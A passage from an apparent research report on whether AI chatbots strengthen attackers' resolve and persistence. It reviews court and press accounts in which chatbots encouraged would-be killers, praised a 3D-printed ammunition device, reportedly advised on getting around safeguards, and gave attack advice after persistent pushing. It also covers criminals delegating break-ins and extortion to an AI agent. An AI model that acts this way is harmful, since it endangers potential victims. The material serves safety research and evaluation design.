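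Playing a character may help participants choose as an attacker would, but it can't make them feel what an attacker would feel after repeated failures. When experts scored the plans, they estimated the chance that the imaginary attacker would fail at each stage and the chance that the security forces would stop him, but not the chance that he would give up. A plan that needs a year of repetitive work could therefore score as well as one that needs a month, provided both were accurate and complete.

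A better model that gave the right DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles that Hong's AI group met, along with some of the failed attempts that might drive an unpaid person to quit. It would do much less to shorten the physical work at the bench.

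## What real cases of AI use by attackers and criminals show

Unlike the novices in the laboratory trials, the people in these cases wanted to hurt someone. They used chatbots before at least four well-known attacks and one attempted attack, and parts of their conversations have become public. These records can show whether a chatbot encouraged someone, how long they planned with its help, and whether it did any of the work for them. They can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, although the order of events sometimes gives a clue. For example, if someone had chosen a target and bought a weapon before first using a chatbot, the chatbot did not give them the idea.

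### Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas morning 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. He later pleaded guilty, and the *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describe his chats with Sarai alongside the rest of his preparations.

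Chail had done most of the planning before he started using the chatbot Sarai. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. That spring he applied to several military and police forces, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He looked for a gun online, settled for a crossbow, and bought it on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, when the project had already lasted most of a year, and used the chatbot for just over three weeks of it.

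During those weeks the chatbot did encourage Chail. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. Three days before the attempt, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. It also agreed that he would be united with it in death, which he later called quite a big motivating factor. In the willingness formula, that belief removes much of the risk (R), because the person no longer minds being killed. Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have strengthened his resolve.

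On 11 December, however, the chatbot had told Chail that his purpose was to live. In a police interview two months later, he said that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan for this reason. If his account is true, the app that encouraged the attack also helped to end it.

Chail's account of changing his mind is open to doubt. About four minutes before his arrest, he sent some thirty people a video announcing the assassination, so any change of mind came very late. The judge found that he had lost touch with reality by then, and a defendant benefits from saying he stopped voluntarily. But the chat log confirms that the chatbot had made the remark. Like Keith, the man who took a bomb into a church, Chail was armed and close to his target when he stopped.

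He would probably have gone to Windsor without Replika, since he already had the motive and the crossbow. It is harder to say whether he would have climbed the wall without the promise of a reunion, or surrendered without the remark about living. The judge gave him nine years in prison and a further five on licence (Lee, 2023, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*).

### Las Vegas and Finland

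In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid the authorities, according to an April 2026 article in the magazine Mother Jones. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. If so, ChatGPT saved him some searching, and he ignored its warnings. Nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT gave him the idea or kept him working on it.

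The Finnish case involves much longer use. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. According to a CNN report based on court documents and cited by Mother Jones, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare for the attack. The Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries. He also used a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

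The attacker's hundreds of queries over four months average only a few a day, but they show that he kept returning to the subject. ChatGPT may have kept alive a fixation that would otherwise have faded. Or he may have been committed from the start and used ChatGPT as an earlier attacker would have used a notebook and a search engine. A stabbing doesn't require four months of preparation, so the conversations were not helping him through a long series of necessary tasks. He may have found the planning itself satisfying. We can't tell from the number of queries which explanation is right. It would help to know whether his interest ever flagged and, if it did, what ChatGPT had told him just before it revived.

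### Florida State University

Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025. A local television station, WCTV, obtained his ChatGPT conversations from the state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, they included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. He last asked ChatGPT a basic question about operating his gun, about three minutes before the shooting began.

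By then the gunman had evidently decided to attack but lacked some information. His question about the courts is better evidence about his motivation, because someone who asks about punishment may still be weighing the consequences. An accurate answer could have discouraged him, unless he expected to die anyway. None of the replies that Mother Jones quotes urged him to attack, although the last one ended by offering to tailor the advice further.

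The criminal trial over the FSU shooting won't begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for allegedly failing to give adequate safety warnings (Wallace, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI as UNF faculty, students weigh AI risks*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three other suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that constitutional free speech rights don't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A court could decide all of these points without deciding whether ChatGPT affected the gunman's willingness to attack.

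### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged her ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of credible and imminent risk, and banned the account instead.

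After OpenAI banned her account, she opened a second one. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI admitted that its system for catching banned users had missed the second account, which it discovered only after the police had named her. The ban therefore did not cut her off from AI or deter her from using OpenAI's products again.

The strongest claim about encouragement comes from a second Mother Jones article, published in November and based on several unnamed sources, which The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises. Van Rootselaar had reportedly used a 3D printer to make an ammunition device with "Jess" on it. The chatbot reportedly called the device "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot praised completed work and then helped with the next step, which might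 keep someone going through a long project. A September article in the same magazine had reported that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the September article did not disclose its sources either.

The public may soon be able to check the leaks against the chat logs. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for keeping the logs sealed. The judge noted that the media had already reported many of the conversations, which suggests that the leaks are at least partly accurate. But the exchange about the device may stay sealed, which would leave the best evidence of encouragement second-hand.

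Victims, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

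It is hard to tell whether Van Rootselaar would have attacked without ChatGPT. She had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and drug abuse, and spent a lot of time with violent and extremist material online. The police had once taken guns from her home and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. This history makes it plausible that she would have attacked anyway. But many people with similar histories never attack anyone, and she seems to have used the chatbot for at least eight months.

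### Cases where the chatbot may have supplied the motive

Some lawsuits go further and allege that a chatbot created the motive. One concerns a Florida man who had become emotionally attached to Google's Gemini. His family's lawyers claim that Gemini sent him on delusional missions and that during one he was armed and close to carrying out a mass casualty attack near Miami airport. Google responded that its safeguards generally work well but AI models are not perfect. In another case, a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his belief that she had tried to poison him.

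These are allegations by people seeking damages, and delusions can begin without a chatbot. If courts confirm them, they would be more relevant to motivation than the better-known attacks are. Chail already had a plan when he went to an app, but a chatbot allegedly gave the Florida man his plan. In the willingness formula, the chatbot would have raised V, the value he placed on success, from zero. Estimates that multiply a fixed number of malicious people by their chance of success would leave out someone like him.

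### What threat assessors have seen

Threat assessors judge whether someone who has caused alarm is likely to become violent, and try to intervene if so. For its April article, Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in this field in the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. They said high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, mostly out of public view.

One of them, Andrea Ringrose of Vancouver, calls the problem "facilitated fixation". She says vulnerable people who want validation of their feelings can now put together in minutes a plan they could not have assembled themselves. Her phrase covers both the encouragement that validation gives and the way a quick plan reduces the effort and skill needed.

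Another assessor, who has psychiatric expertise, had seen about half a dozen recent cases. He said that the people involved were insecure and that getting technical information gave them a feeling of power, which he called "intoxicating and reinforcing". If he is right, a dry factual answer can be as encouraging as praise, and filters for dangerous information might reduce motivation as well as knowledge. The experiment proposed earlier, which would hold the technical content constant and vary only the tone, would miss any encouragement that came from the content itself.

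The assessors were cautious about causes. One warned that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can make people violent, because a shooter's motives are usually complex, with several influences. Their testimony still deserves some weight because they look at a person's whole life, not just the chat log. But they see only people who have already alarmed somebody. In most of the half-dozen cases, the concern was workplace violence, and investigators found the chats after opening the case for other reasons.

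Cases involving chatbots would also become more common as more people used chatbots, even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose an assessor handles 50 people a year, and the share of such people who use chatbots rises from 10% to 60%. Cases with chat logs would rise from 5 to 30 a year even if everyone would have behaved the same way without AI. To find an effect, assessors would have to compare users with non-users who were equally troubled at the start, and see which group moved closer to violence.

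### How ten chatbots responded to signs of violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to someone who seems to be planning an attack, and published the findings in March 2026 in a report called *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios, ranging from school attacks to political assassinations, on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. They hinted at violent intentions before asking for practical help.

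The researchers scored help and discouragement separately. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* reports that a response counted as discouragement if the chatbot recognised the violent intent and warned the user about safety, morality or the law. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

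Claude was also the only one that consistently discouraged users. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Claude refused in 68% of responses and discouraged users in 76%, so at least 8% of its responses included a warning without a refusal. A user who receives a warning along with an answer may skip the warning, as the Las Vegas bomber seems to have done.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. According to a copy of the CCDH's summary on the blog Collecting My Thoughts, *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, no other chatbot explicitly did so. That finding depends on a narrow definition of encouragement, since DeepSeek ended one conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which many people would consider encouraging. The reportedly friendly response to Van Rootselaar's 3D-printed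 device might not have counted either. The test therefore probably understates how often chatbots say things that could make a person more willing to cause harm, but it gives a clearer picture of how often they refuse.

Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Results for a user posing as a 13-year-old may not apply to adults, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The researchers had no intention of attacking anyone, so the test can't show whether discouragement works.

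Short tests may also miss changes during a conversation. In April 2026, a Mother Jones reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting while talking to ChatGPT for about 20 minutes (Mother Jones, 2026). ChatGPT resisted at first, gave extensive advice and a lot of encouragement after some pushing, and later stopped cooperating. A researcher who scored only the first or last response would have rated the chatbot safe.

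### Persuading people out of harmful beliefs

A chatbot that can reinforce a belief may also be able to weaken one. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Some then discussed it with a version of GPT-4 instructed to change their minds, while others talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. In the first group, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

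This could affect intent when someone's motive rests on a false claim. The Connecticut man reportedly believed that his mother had tried to poison him, and a chatbot that patiently asked for his evidence might have made him less sure. But he was apparently delusional, while the participants in the experiment were ordinary believers who had agreed to a discussion. Other motives don't depend on a factual mistake. Chail's grievance was about the Amritsar massacre, which really happened, so nobody could have talked him out of it by correcting the facts.

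The experiment gives some reason to question Simi and colleagues' advice not to argue with extremists about ideology, since arguments tailored to each person's own reasons weakened the average participant's belief instead of hardening it. But it didn't test members of violent movements, and it measured belief, not behaviour. The remark that Chail says stopped him was about his own life, which is closer to what a counsellor might say than to an argument about British rule in India.

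Conversations that prevent violence rarely become public. We know about Chail's conversations only because he had already entered the castle grounds with a crossbow.

### Chat logs as warning signs

Threat assessors call the hints that attackers drop before they act "leakage." People now leak their plans to chatbots, sometimes over months and in great detail. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, his Replika chatbot. A human confidant might have called the police, but nothing he told Replika led to such a call. In the Tumbler Ridge case, automated monitoring produced a warning eight months before the attack, and the failure came when people decided how to respond.

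OpenAI told the Canadian government that it has since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police and would now report an account like Van Rootselaar's first one. A report might not have prevented the attack, because the police already knew about some of her behaviour.

More reporting also means more mistakes. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose that one in ten million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users in early 2026 was planning an attack, or about 80 people. A monitoring system that caught 90% of them would find about 72. If it also wrongly flagged one in 100,000 other users, it would flag about 8,000 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes, but they usually know only what the user has typed.

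Some conversations also go unmonitored. OpenAI has more than nine million users on business plans, and AI companies usually promise not to look at those conversations except in unusual circumstances. An industry source told Mother Jones that a worker who began fantasising about violence on such an account would probably go unnoticed.

### Delegation in cybercrime

None of the violent attackers is known to have handed much of the work to AI, but some criminal hackers have, and the companies whose models they used have published detailed accounts.

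In a threat report of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The agent helped carry out the break-ins, went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. Reading the financial records of that many organisations is tedious, and a person working alone might give up or settle for fewer victims.

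That November, Anthropic reported on a spying campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. If those percentages referred to human working time, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets without working longer hours. The real time saving was probably smaller, because the agent may have done work that no person would have bothered with, and it sometimes invented results, which someone then had to check.

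The spying case is strong evidence that attackers delegate work to AI, but it reveals little about persistence, because government hackers have salaries and superiors and were unlikely to quit out of boredom. The extortionist is a better comparison for a lone actor, because he appears to have decided for himself to continue. But he made his money by finishing each job, and we don't know whether he would have stopped after three victims without the agent.

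Other cases in Anthropic's August report are mainly about skill. One person sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200 a copy, although Anthropic judged that he couldn't have built or repaired its main parts without Claude. North Korean workers who could barely write code used Claude to get jobs at technology companies and keep them for months. They already had a reason to persist, because their government had sent them to earn money for it, and Claude made up for the skills they lacked.

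OpenAI's October 2025 threat report found that malicious groups were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and were not gaining new kinds of ability from its models. This fits the idea that the first benefit of AI is saved effort. Models have since become far more capable, particularly at breaking into computers, so AI can now do more for criminals than the report described.

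AI agents might also keep newcomers in cybercrime for longer. Burnout drives some people out of this work, and an agent that handled the servers and customers might prevent it. AI companies' reports can't show whether this happens, because a company usually closes the account when it discovers the crime. The report can therefore describe how much someone did before the ban, but not when they would have lost interest.

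Underground forums keep records for longer, so researchers could compare how many months newcomers stayed active before and after capable agents became available. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because someone who can ask an AI for help has less reason to visit a forum and might stop posting while committing more crimes.

### Would they have acted anyway?

The violent cases lack a comparison group. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers will be among them by chance. Suppose 200 people a year carry out attacks of this kind, and half of all adults use chatbots. About 100 of the attackers would have chat histories even if chatbots had influenced none of them. If chatbots made their users 20% more likely to attack, the number would be about 120. A handful of famous cases is too few to tell these possibilities apart. Even with a full count, researchers would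 also need to know how often similar people who did not attack used chatbots.

Reporting makes the few known cases even less representative, because journalists and lawyers look for the most shocking replies, and logs full of refusals don't make the news. Other errors understate AI use. Attackers may have deleted conversations or used models on their own computers, and an investigator who finds an obvious motive may never ask about chatbots.

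The Chail case is least affected by these problems because a judge examined the chats together with the journal, the purchases and evidence from three psychiatrists. It is also the only one of the five in which the published timeline clearly shows that the intention came before the chatbot. It supports the fairly limited conclusion that a chatbot can strengthen the resolve of someone who already has a plan and may also help them drop it. If the logs confirm the reported praise for Van Rootselaar's work, that would be further evidence that a chatbot can strengthen resolve.

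These cases provide almost no evidence about long and difficult projects. The attackers used a crossbow, a knife, guns and an explosion, and only the explosion required more than a little technical work. That fits Olvera's argument that people who want to cause harm will choose simple methods even when they have AI, although the people in these cases may never have considered anything harder. None of them is known to have spent months failing at a task and then carried on because a chatbot helped or reassured them. The boy in Finland planned for months, but his attack didn't require that much planning. An attacker's chat log would be much more informative if it contained repeated failures, a statement that he was about to give up, and the chatbot's reply.

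## How an evaluation could measure effort and persistence

An experiment could show what happens when discouraged people turn to an AI. The project they work on can be harmless, but it has to be long, dull and prone to failure.

### A harmless project worth quitting

One suitable project is to reconstruct the families of a village from scans of its handwritten parish registers. A participant reads the entries, works out which Mary Carter married which John Webb, and submits one family at a time to an automatic checker. The checker rejects any family with a mistake but doesn't show where the mistake is. If each family takes about five hours, 12 families would take about 60 hours, spread over eight weeks of spare time. An AI could help with nearly all of this, so a second project should involve tedious physical work, such as building a wooden clock from a kit. The clock would count as finished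 once it keeps time to within a minute over a day.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot study, sets out what a good stand-in task needs. Most importantly, the task should be safe even when someone makes a mistake, which rules out ingredients that become dangerous if mixed wrongly. It should also resemble what the imagined attacker would do, divide into segments, and have results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. Parish registers do well on all of these except resemblance, since tedium is all they share with a harmful project.

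The Los Alamos researchers also want a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI. That suits a study of skill, but a study of persistence needs a task that many people quit and some finish. If the task is obviously impossible, everyone will reasonably quit, and the results won't distinguish more persistent people from less persistent ones.

The suggestion to make a task harder with missing or mislabelled materials is useful here because it lets researchers plant failures. Some families could include two cousins with the same name, which would mislead nearly everyone the first time. The researchers would choose at random who gets such a family in the first week. Otherwise, the people who failed most would also tend to be the least able, and researchers couldn't tell whether failure or low ability had made them quit.

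### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who start | People who transcribe a first page, out of everyone offered the project | Website log |
| Time to quitting | Hours worked, and days passed, between starting and giving up | A "stop" button; two weeks without work also counts |
| Attempts after a failure | New submissions after a rejected one, until the person succeeds or quits | Checker's log, for everyone |
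| Human hours per completed step | All the hours a group works, divided by the families it completes | Active time on the website, including time spent checking an AI's work |
| Reported effort | Ratings of effort and frustration, with estimates of the hours left and the chance of finishing | Short questionnaire after each session and on quitting |
| Lowest pay to continue | The smallest payment for which the person would work another hour | A pricing exercise with real money |

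To measure the share of people who start, researchers have to tell them what help they will get before they decide. But this can bias the later measures. If 40 people in 100 start without AI and 60 start with it, the extra 20 are probably less keen and may quit sooner, which would make AI appear to reduce persistence. The researchers should therefore recruit a second set of people and assign them to groups only after they have completed their first family.

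The count of attempts after a failure should include attempts by people who never succeed, which Hong and colleagues did not report. The hours per step should also include hours worked by people who quit. Suppose a group without AI completes 20 families in 200 hours, or ten hours per family. A group with AI works 120 hours, including 40 spent checking the AI's answers, and completes 30 families, or four hours per family. Leaving out the checking would lower that figure to about 2.7 hours and overstate the time the AI saved.

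The questionnaire covers two terms in the willingness formula, the remaining effort (E) and the perceived chance of success (p). Asking participants about both again when they quit would show which had changed.

The lowest pay people would accept for an hour of work is a more sensitive measure, because AI can make work less unpleasant without changing whether anyone quits. People who are simply asked for a figure may exaggerate to get more pay. The standard solution in experimental economics is to have a computer draw a wage at random after the person names a figure. The person works an hour at that wage if it is at least as high as their figure, and otherwise doesn't work. Exaggerating can't raise the wage and may lose them work they would gladly have done, so it is best to be honest. If the average figure is $20 without AI and $15 with it, AI has made an hour of the project $5 less unpleasant.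 Researchers should use a separate sample for this, because the payments would change how long people stay.

### Survival analysis

Average time to quitting is hard to calculate because some people finish and others are still working when the study ends. Leaving these people out would make the group look less persistent than it was. Survival analysis, which is also used to study deaths and machine breakdowns, avoids this problem by calculating a quitting hazard for each period. The hazard for a week is the number of people who quit during it divided by the number who were working when it began. The table shows three weeks of data for 100 invented participants.

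| Week | Working at the start | Quit | Finished | Quitting hazard | Estimated perseverance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 60 | 9 | 21 | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 12 | 10% | 61% |

The last column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is the product of the shares who did not quit in each week so far. For week 3 it is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.61. At the end, 15 people are still working. Statisticians call them censored, because the time when they would have quit or finished is unknown. They count in every week they worked, and the calculation requires no assumption about what they did next.

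Someone who finishes in week 1 can't quit in week 2, so finishing can reduce the number of people who quit. Of the 100 participants, 32 quit, but the estimate implies that 39 would have quit if nobody had finished. That assumes the finishers would have quit at the same rate as everyone else. They were probably more motivated, so 39 is likely too high.

An AI can reduce the number of people who quit by shortening a project, without making anyone more persistent. In the earlier invented project, with a quitting hazard of 5% a week, 93 people in 100 quit if the work takes 52 weeks and 74 quit if it takes 26. A study should therefore report both the hazard, which shows whether AI changes willingness from week to week, and the share who ever quit, which matters more to potential victims. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes how to plan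 medical trials around either quantity.

To compare two groups when the hazard changes over time, researchers can fit the model

log(h / (1 − h)) = a_t + b

Here h is the hazard in week t, a_t is a separate baseline for each week, and b is the effect of being in the group with AI. A negative b means that people with AI quit less. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this kind to study when AI agents end a 20-step exercise, and treats agents still going at step 20 as censored. Hong and colleagues also used survival curves, but to measure time to success.

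### Four groups

Participants would be in one of four groups, all with access to the internet.

| Group | Answers questions | Encourages | Does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | No | No |
| Information only | Yes | No | No |
| Encouragement only | No | Yes | No |
| AI that does the work | Yes | No | Yes |

The information-only AI explains old handwriting and how to match records, in a neutral tone, but won't transcribe anything. The encouraging AI is told whether the checker has accepted a family but has no access to the registers. It praises progress and tells people that setbacks are normal. The last AI answers questions in the same neutral tone as the first, but also transcribes pages and proposes families on request.

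Comparing the information group and the encouragement group separately with the no-AI group isolates the effect of each kind of help. To isolate the effect of delegation, the evaluation should compare the group whose AI does the work with the information group, because people in both groups can ask questions. Using the no-AI group instead would mix the effect of delegation with that of information.

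People in the encouragement group may also benefit just from having something to talk to, whatever it replies. To allow for this, people in the other groups could write a short diary after each session. Technical answers may also be encouraging in themselves, as one threat assessor suggested. His suggestion would be supported if people in the information group became more confident before they had completed more families. Comparing how many people in each group quit after the same planted failure would also help.

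Ordinary assistants inform, encourage and do the work at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate ones. For example, reassurance may work only on someone who can also get technical help. Adding a fifth group with an ordinary commercial assistant would measure the combined effect, but it would require about a quarter more participants.

Halfway through the study, the researchers could also take the encouraging AI away from a random half of the people still using it. If those people soon quit, their persistence had depended on continued access to the AI. If they lasted as long as those who kept it, its early encouragement had a lasting effect, and banning a discouraged attacker's account at that stage might come too late.

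### Making quitting real

Pay can affect when people quit, as METR saw when it timed skilled professionals on software tasks to compare them with AI (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). METR paid bonuses for success and for speed, which gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Some also gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or bored. Although METR was paying people for up to eight hours a task, their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that hour and a half artificially low.

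Hourly pay in Hong's trial had the opposite effect, so neither study can show how long people would have persisted otherwise. METR's unsuccessful attempts may still be useful. METR reasonably excluded them when it calculated how long each task takes, but it recorded contractors' screens and audio, and someone could review the recordings to find out when people gave up and what had happened just before.

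A study of persistence should pay participants a flat fee, such as $300, whether they quit on the first day or work for eight weeks. Leaving should take one click. A separate prize of, say, $200 should go only to people who finish. The prize gives participants a reason to continue and, like an attacker's project, yields nothing for partial success.

Participants also need appealing alternatives to the project. They work at home, so they can go out or watch television, but the researchers could also offer an easier project with a smaller prize, such as copying 20 printed pages for $50. Switching to the easier project would be a harmless version of weapon substitution, and the researchers should count it separately from quitting.

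Researchers would need a pilot study to set the size of the prize. If the prize is too small, almost everyone will quit in the first week, and if it is too large, almost nobody will quit. A good target is for about half of the no-AI group to quit during the study.

### How many people the study needs

The precision of a survival study depends on how many people quit rather than on how many take part. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, a paper on medical trials, uses Schoenfeld's formula for the number of events required:

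D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [(ln r)² × p × (1 − p)]

D is the number of quits in the two groups together, r is the quitting hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other, and p is the share of participants in one of the groups. The term z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The term z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For groups of equal size and a 30% lower hazard, r is 0.7 and

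D = 7.85 / (0.127 × 0.25) ≈ 247

If half of the participants quit, each comparison needs about 494 people.

| Reduction in the quitting hazard | Quits needed per comparison | People in two groups | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 132 | 264 |
| 30% | 247 | 494 | 988 |
| 15% | 1,189 | 2,378 | 4,756 |

Making three comparisons creates three chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the number needed to detect a 30% reduction to 330 quits per comparison and about 1,320 people in all. People who finish early can't quit, so the share expected to quit has to account for them.

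In Hong's trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. Putting 25 into the formula and solving for r gives about 3, so the trial could reliably have detected a difference in quitting between the groups only if it was about threefold or larger. The true threshold is probably higher, because some of the 25 may have been ill or busy rather than unwilling to continue.

About 16% of Hong's participants fell into that category. At that rate, a trial would need about 1,500 people to produce 247 quits, and at Hong's cost of about $12,400 a person, it would cost almost $19 million. Making it easier to quit is much cheaper than recruiting ten times as many people.

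The Los Alamos researchers doubt that uplift studies can ever have much statistical power, because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. These differences are a serious problem for a laboratory study of ten people, but less so for an online study that can enroll a thousand, because random assignment will roughly balance them across groups.

### Testing whether a model urges people on

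Researchers can gather some of the evidence by testing a model without human participants. They could write conversations in which an imaginary user describes a long project, reports several failures and says they are thinking of giving up. Raters who don't know which model wrote the replies would then sort them into four types: urging the user to continue, staying neutral, supporting the decision to stop, and offering to take over the work.

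Encouraging people to keep going is often right, as with a student struggling with a thesis. The researchers should therefore run each conversation in two versions, one innocent and one in which the user has hinted that the project is meant to hurt someone. Neither version needs any technical content. A good model would encourage the user in the innocent version and stop encouraging the user in the other. A model that encouraged 80% of users in both versions would not be responding to the hints, and one that encouraged nobody would be safe but discouraging to work with.

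The conversations should be long, and raters should score each one at several points, since a reporter found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed more than once in 20 minutes. The researchers should also repeat each conversation many times, because a model's replies vary.

This test would take days instead of months, so a company could run it on every new model. But it would measure only what a model writes. To find out whether the score matters, researchers could give participants in the main study different models and see whether people using the more encouraging ones work longer.

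### How long an agent works before it fails

Delegation saves effort only until the AI fails and a person has to sort out the problem. METR's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every seven months.

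Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of how success falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks and about 6% of 40-hour tasks. The formula also implies that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, that length would be 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

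In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in February that agents' hazards probably decline (Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). If k is 0.6, the agent with a half-life of ten hours completes 35% of 20-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks, so long jobs look much more feasible than under a constant hazard. METR's contractors sometimes quit, so the human figure reflects their patience and pay as well as their ability.

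*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) undermines the conclusion that the hazard falls. It shows that one can't tell from a curve like Hamilton's whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. If some tasks are harder than others, the combined curve flattens as it would if the hazard were falling, even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Ord had mentioned this difficulty in a footnote.

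Running the same task repeatedly provides some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. It might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always complete half of them and never complete the rest. Running each task once would give the same expected success rate in both cases. If each task were run twice, the agent would be expected to succeed both times on 25% of tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in an older release, and for three of the five that could be tested in a newer one.

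That result assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, so it is unclear whether agents' hazards rise or fall during realistic work.

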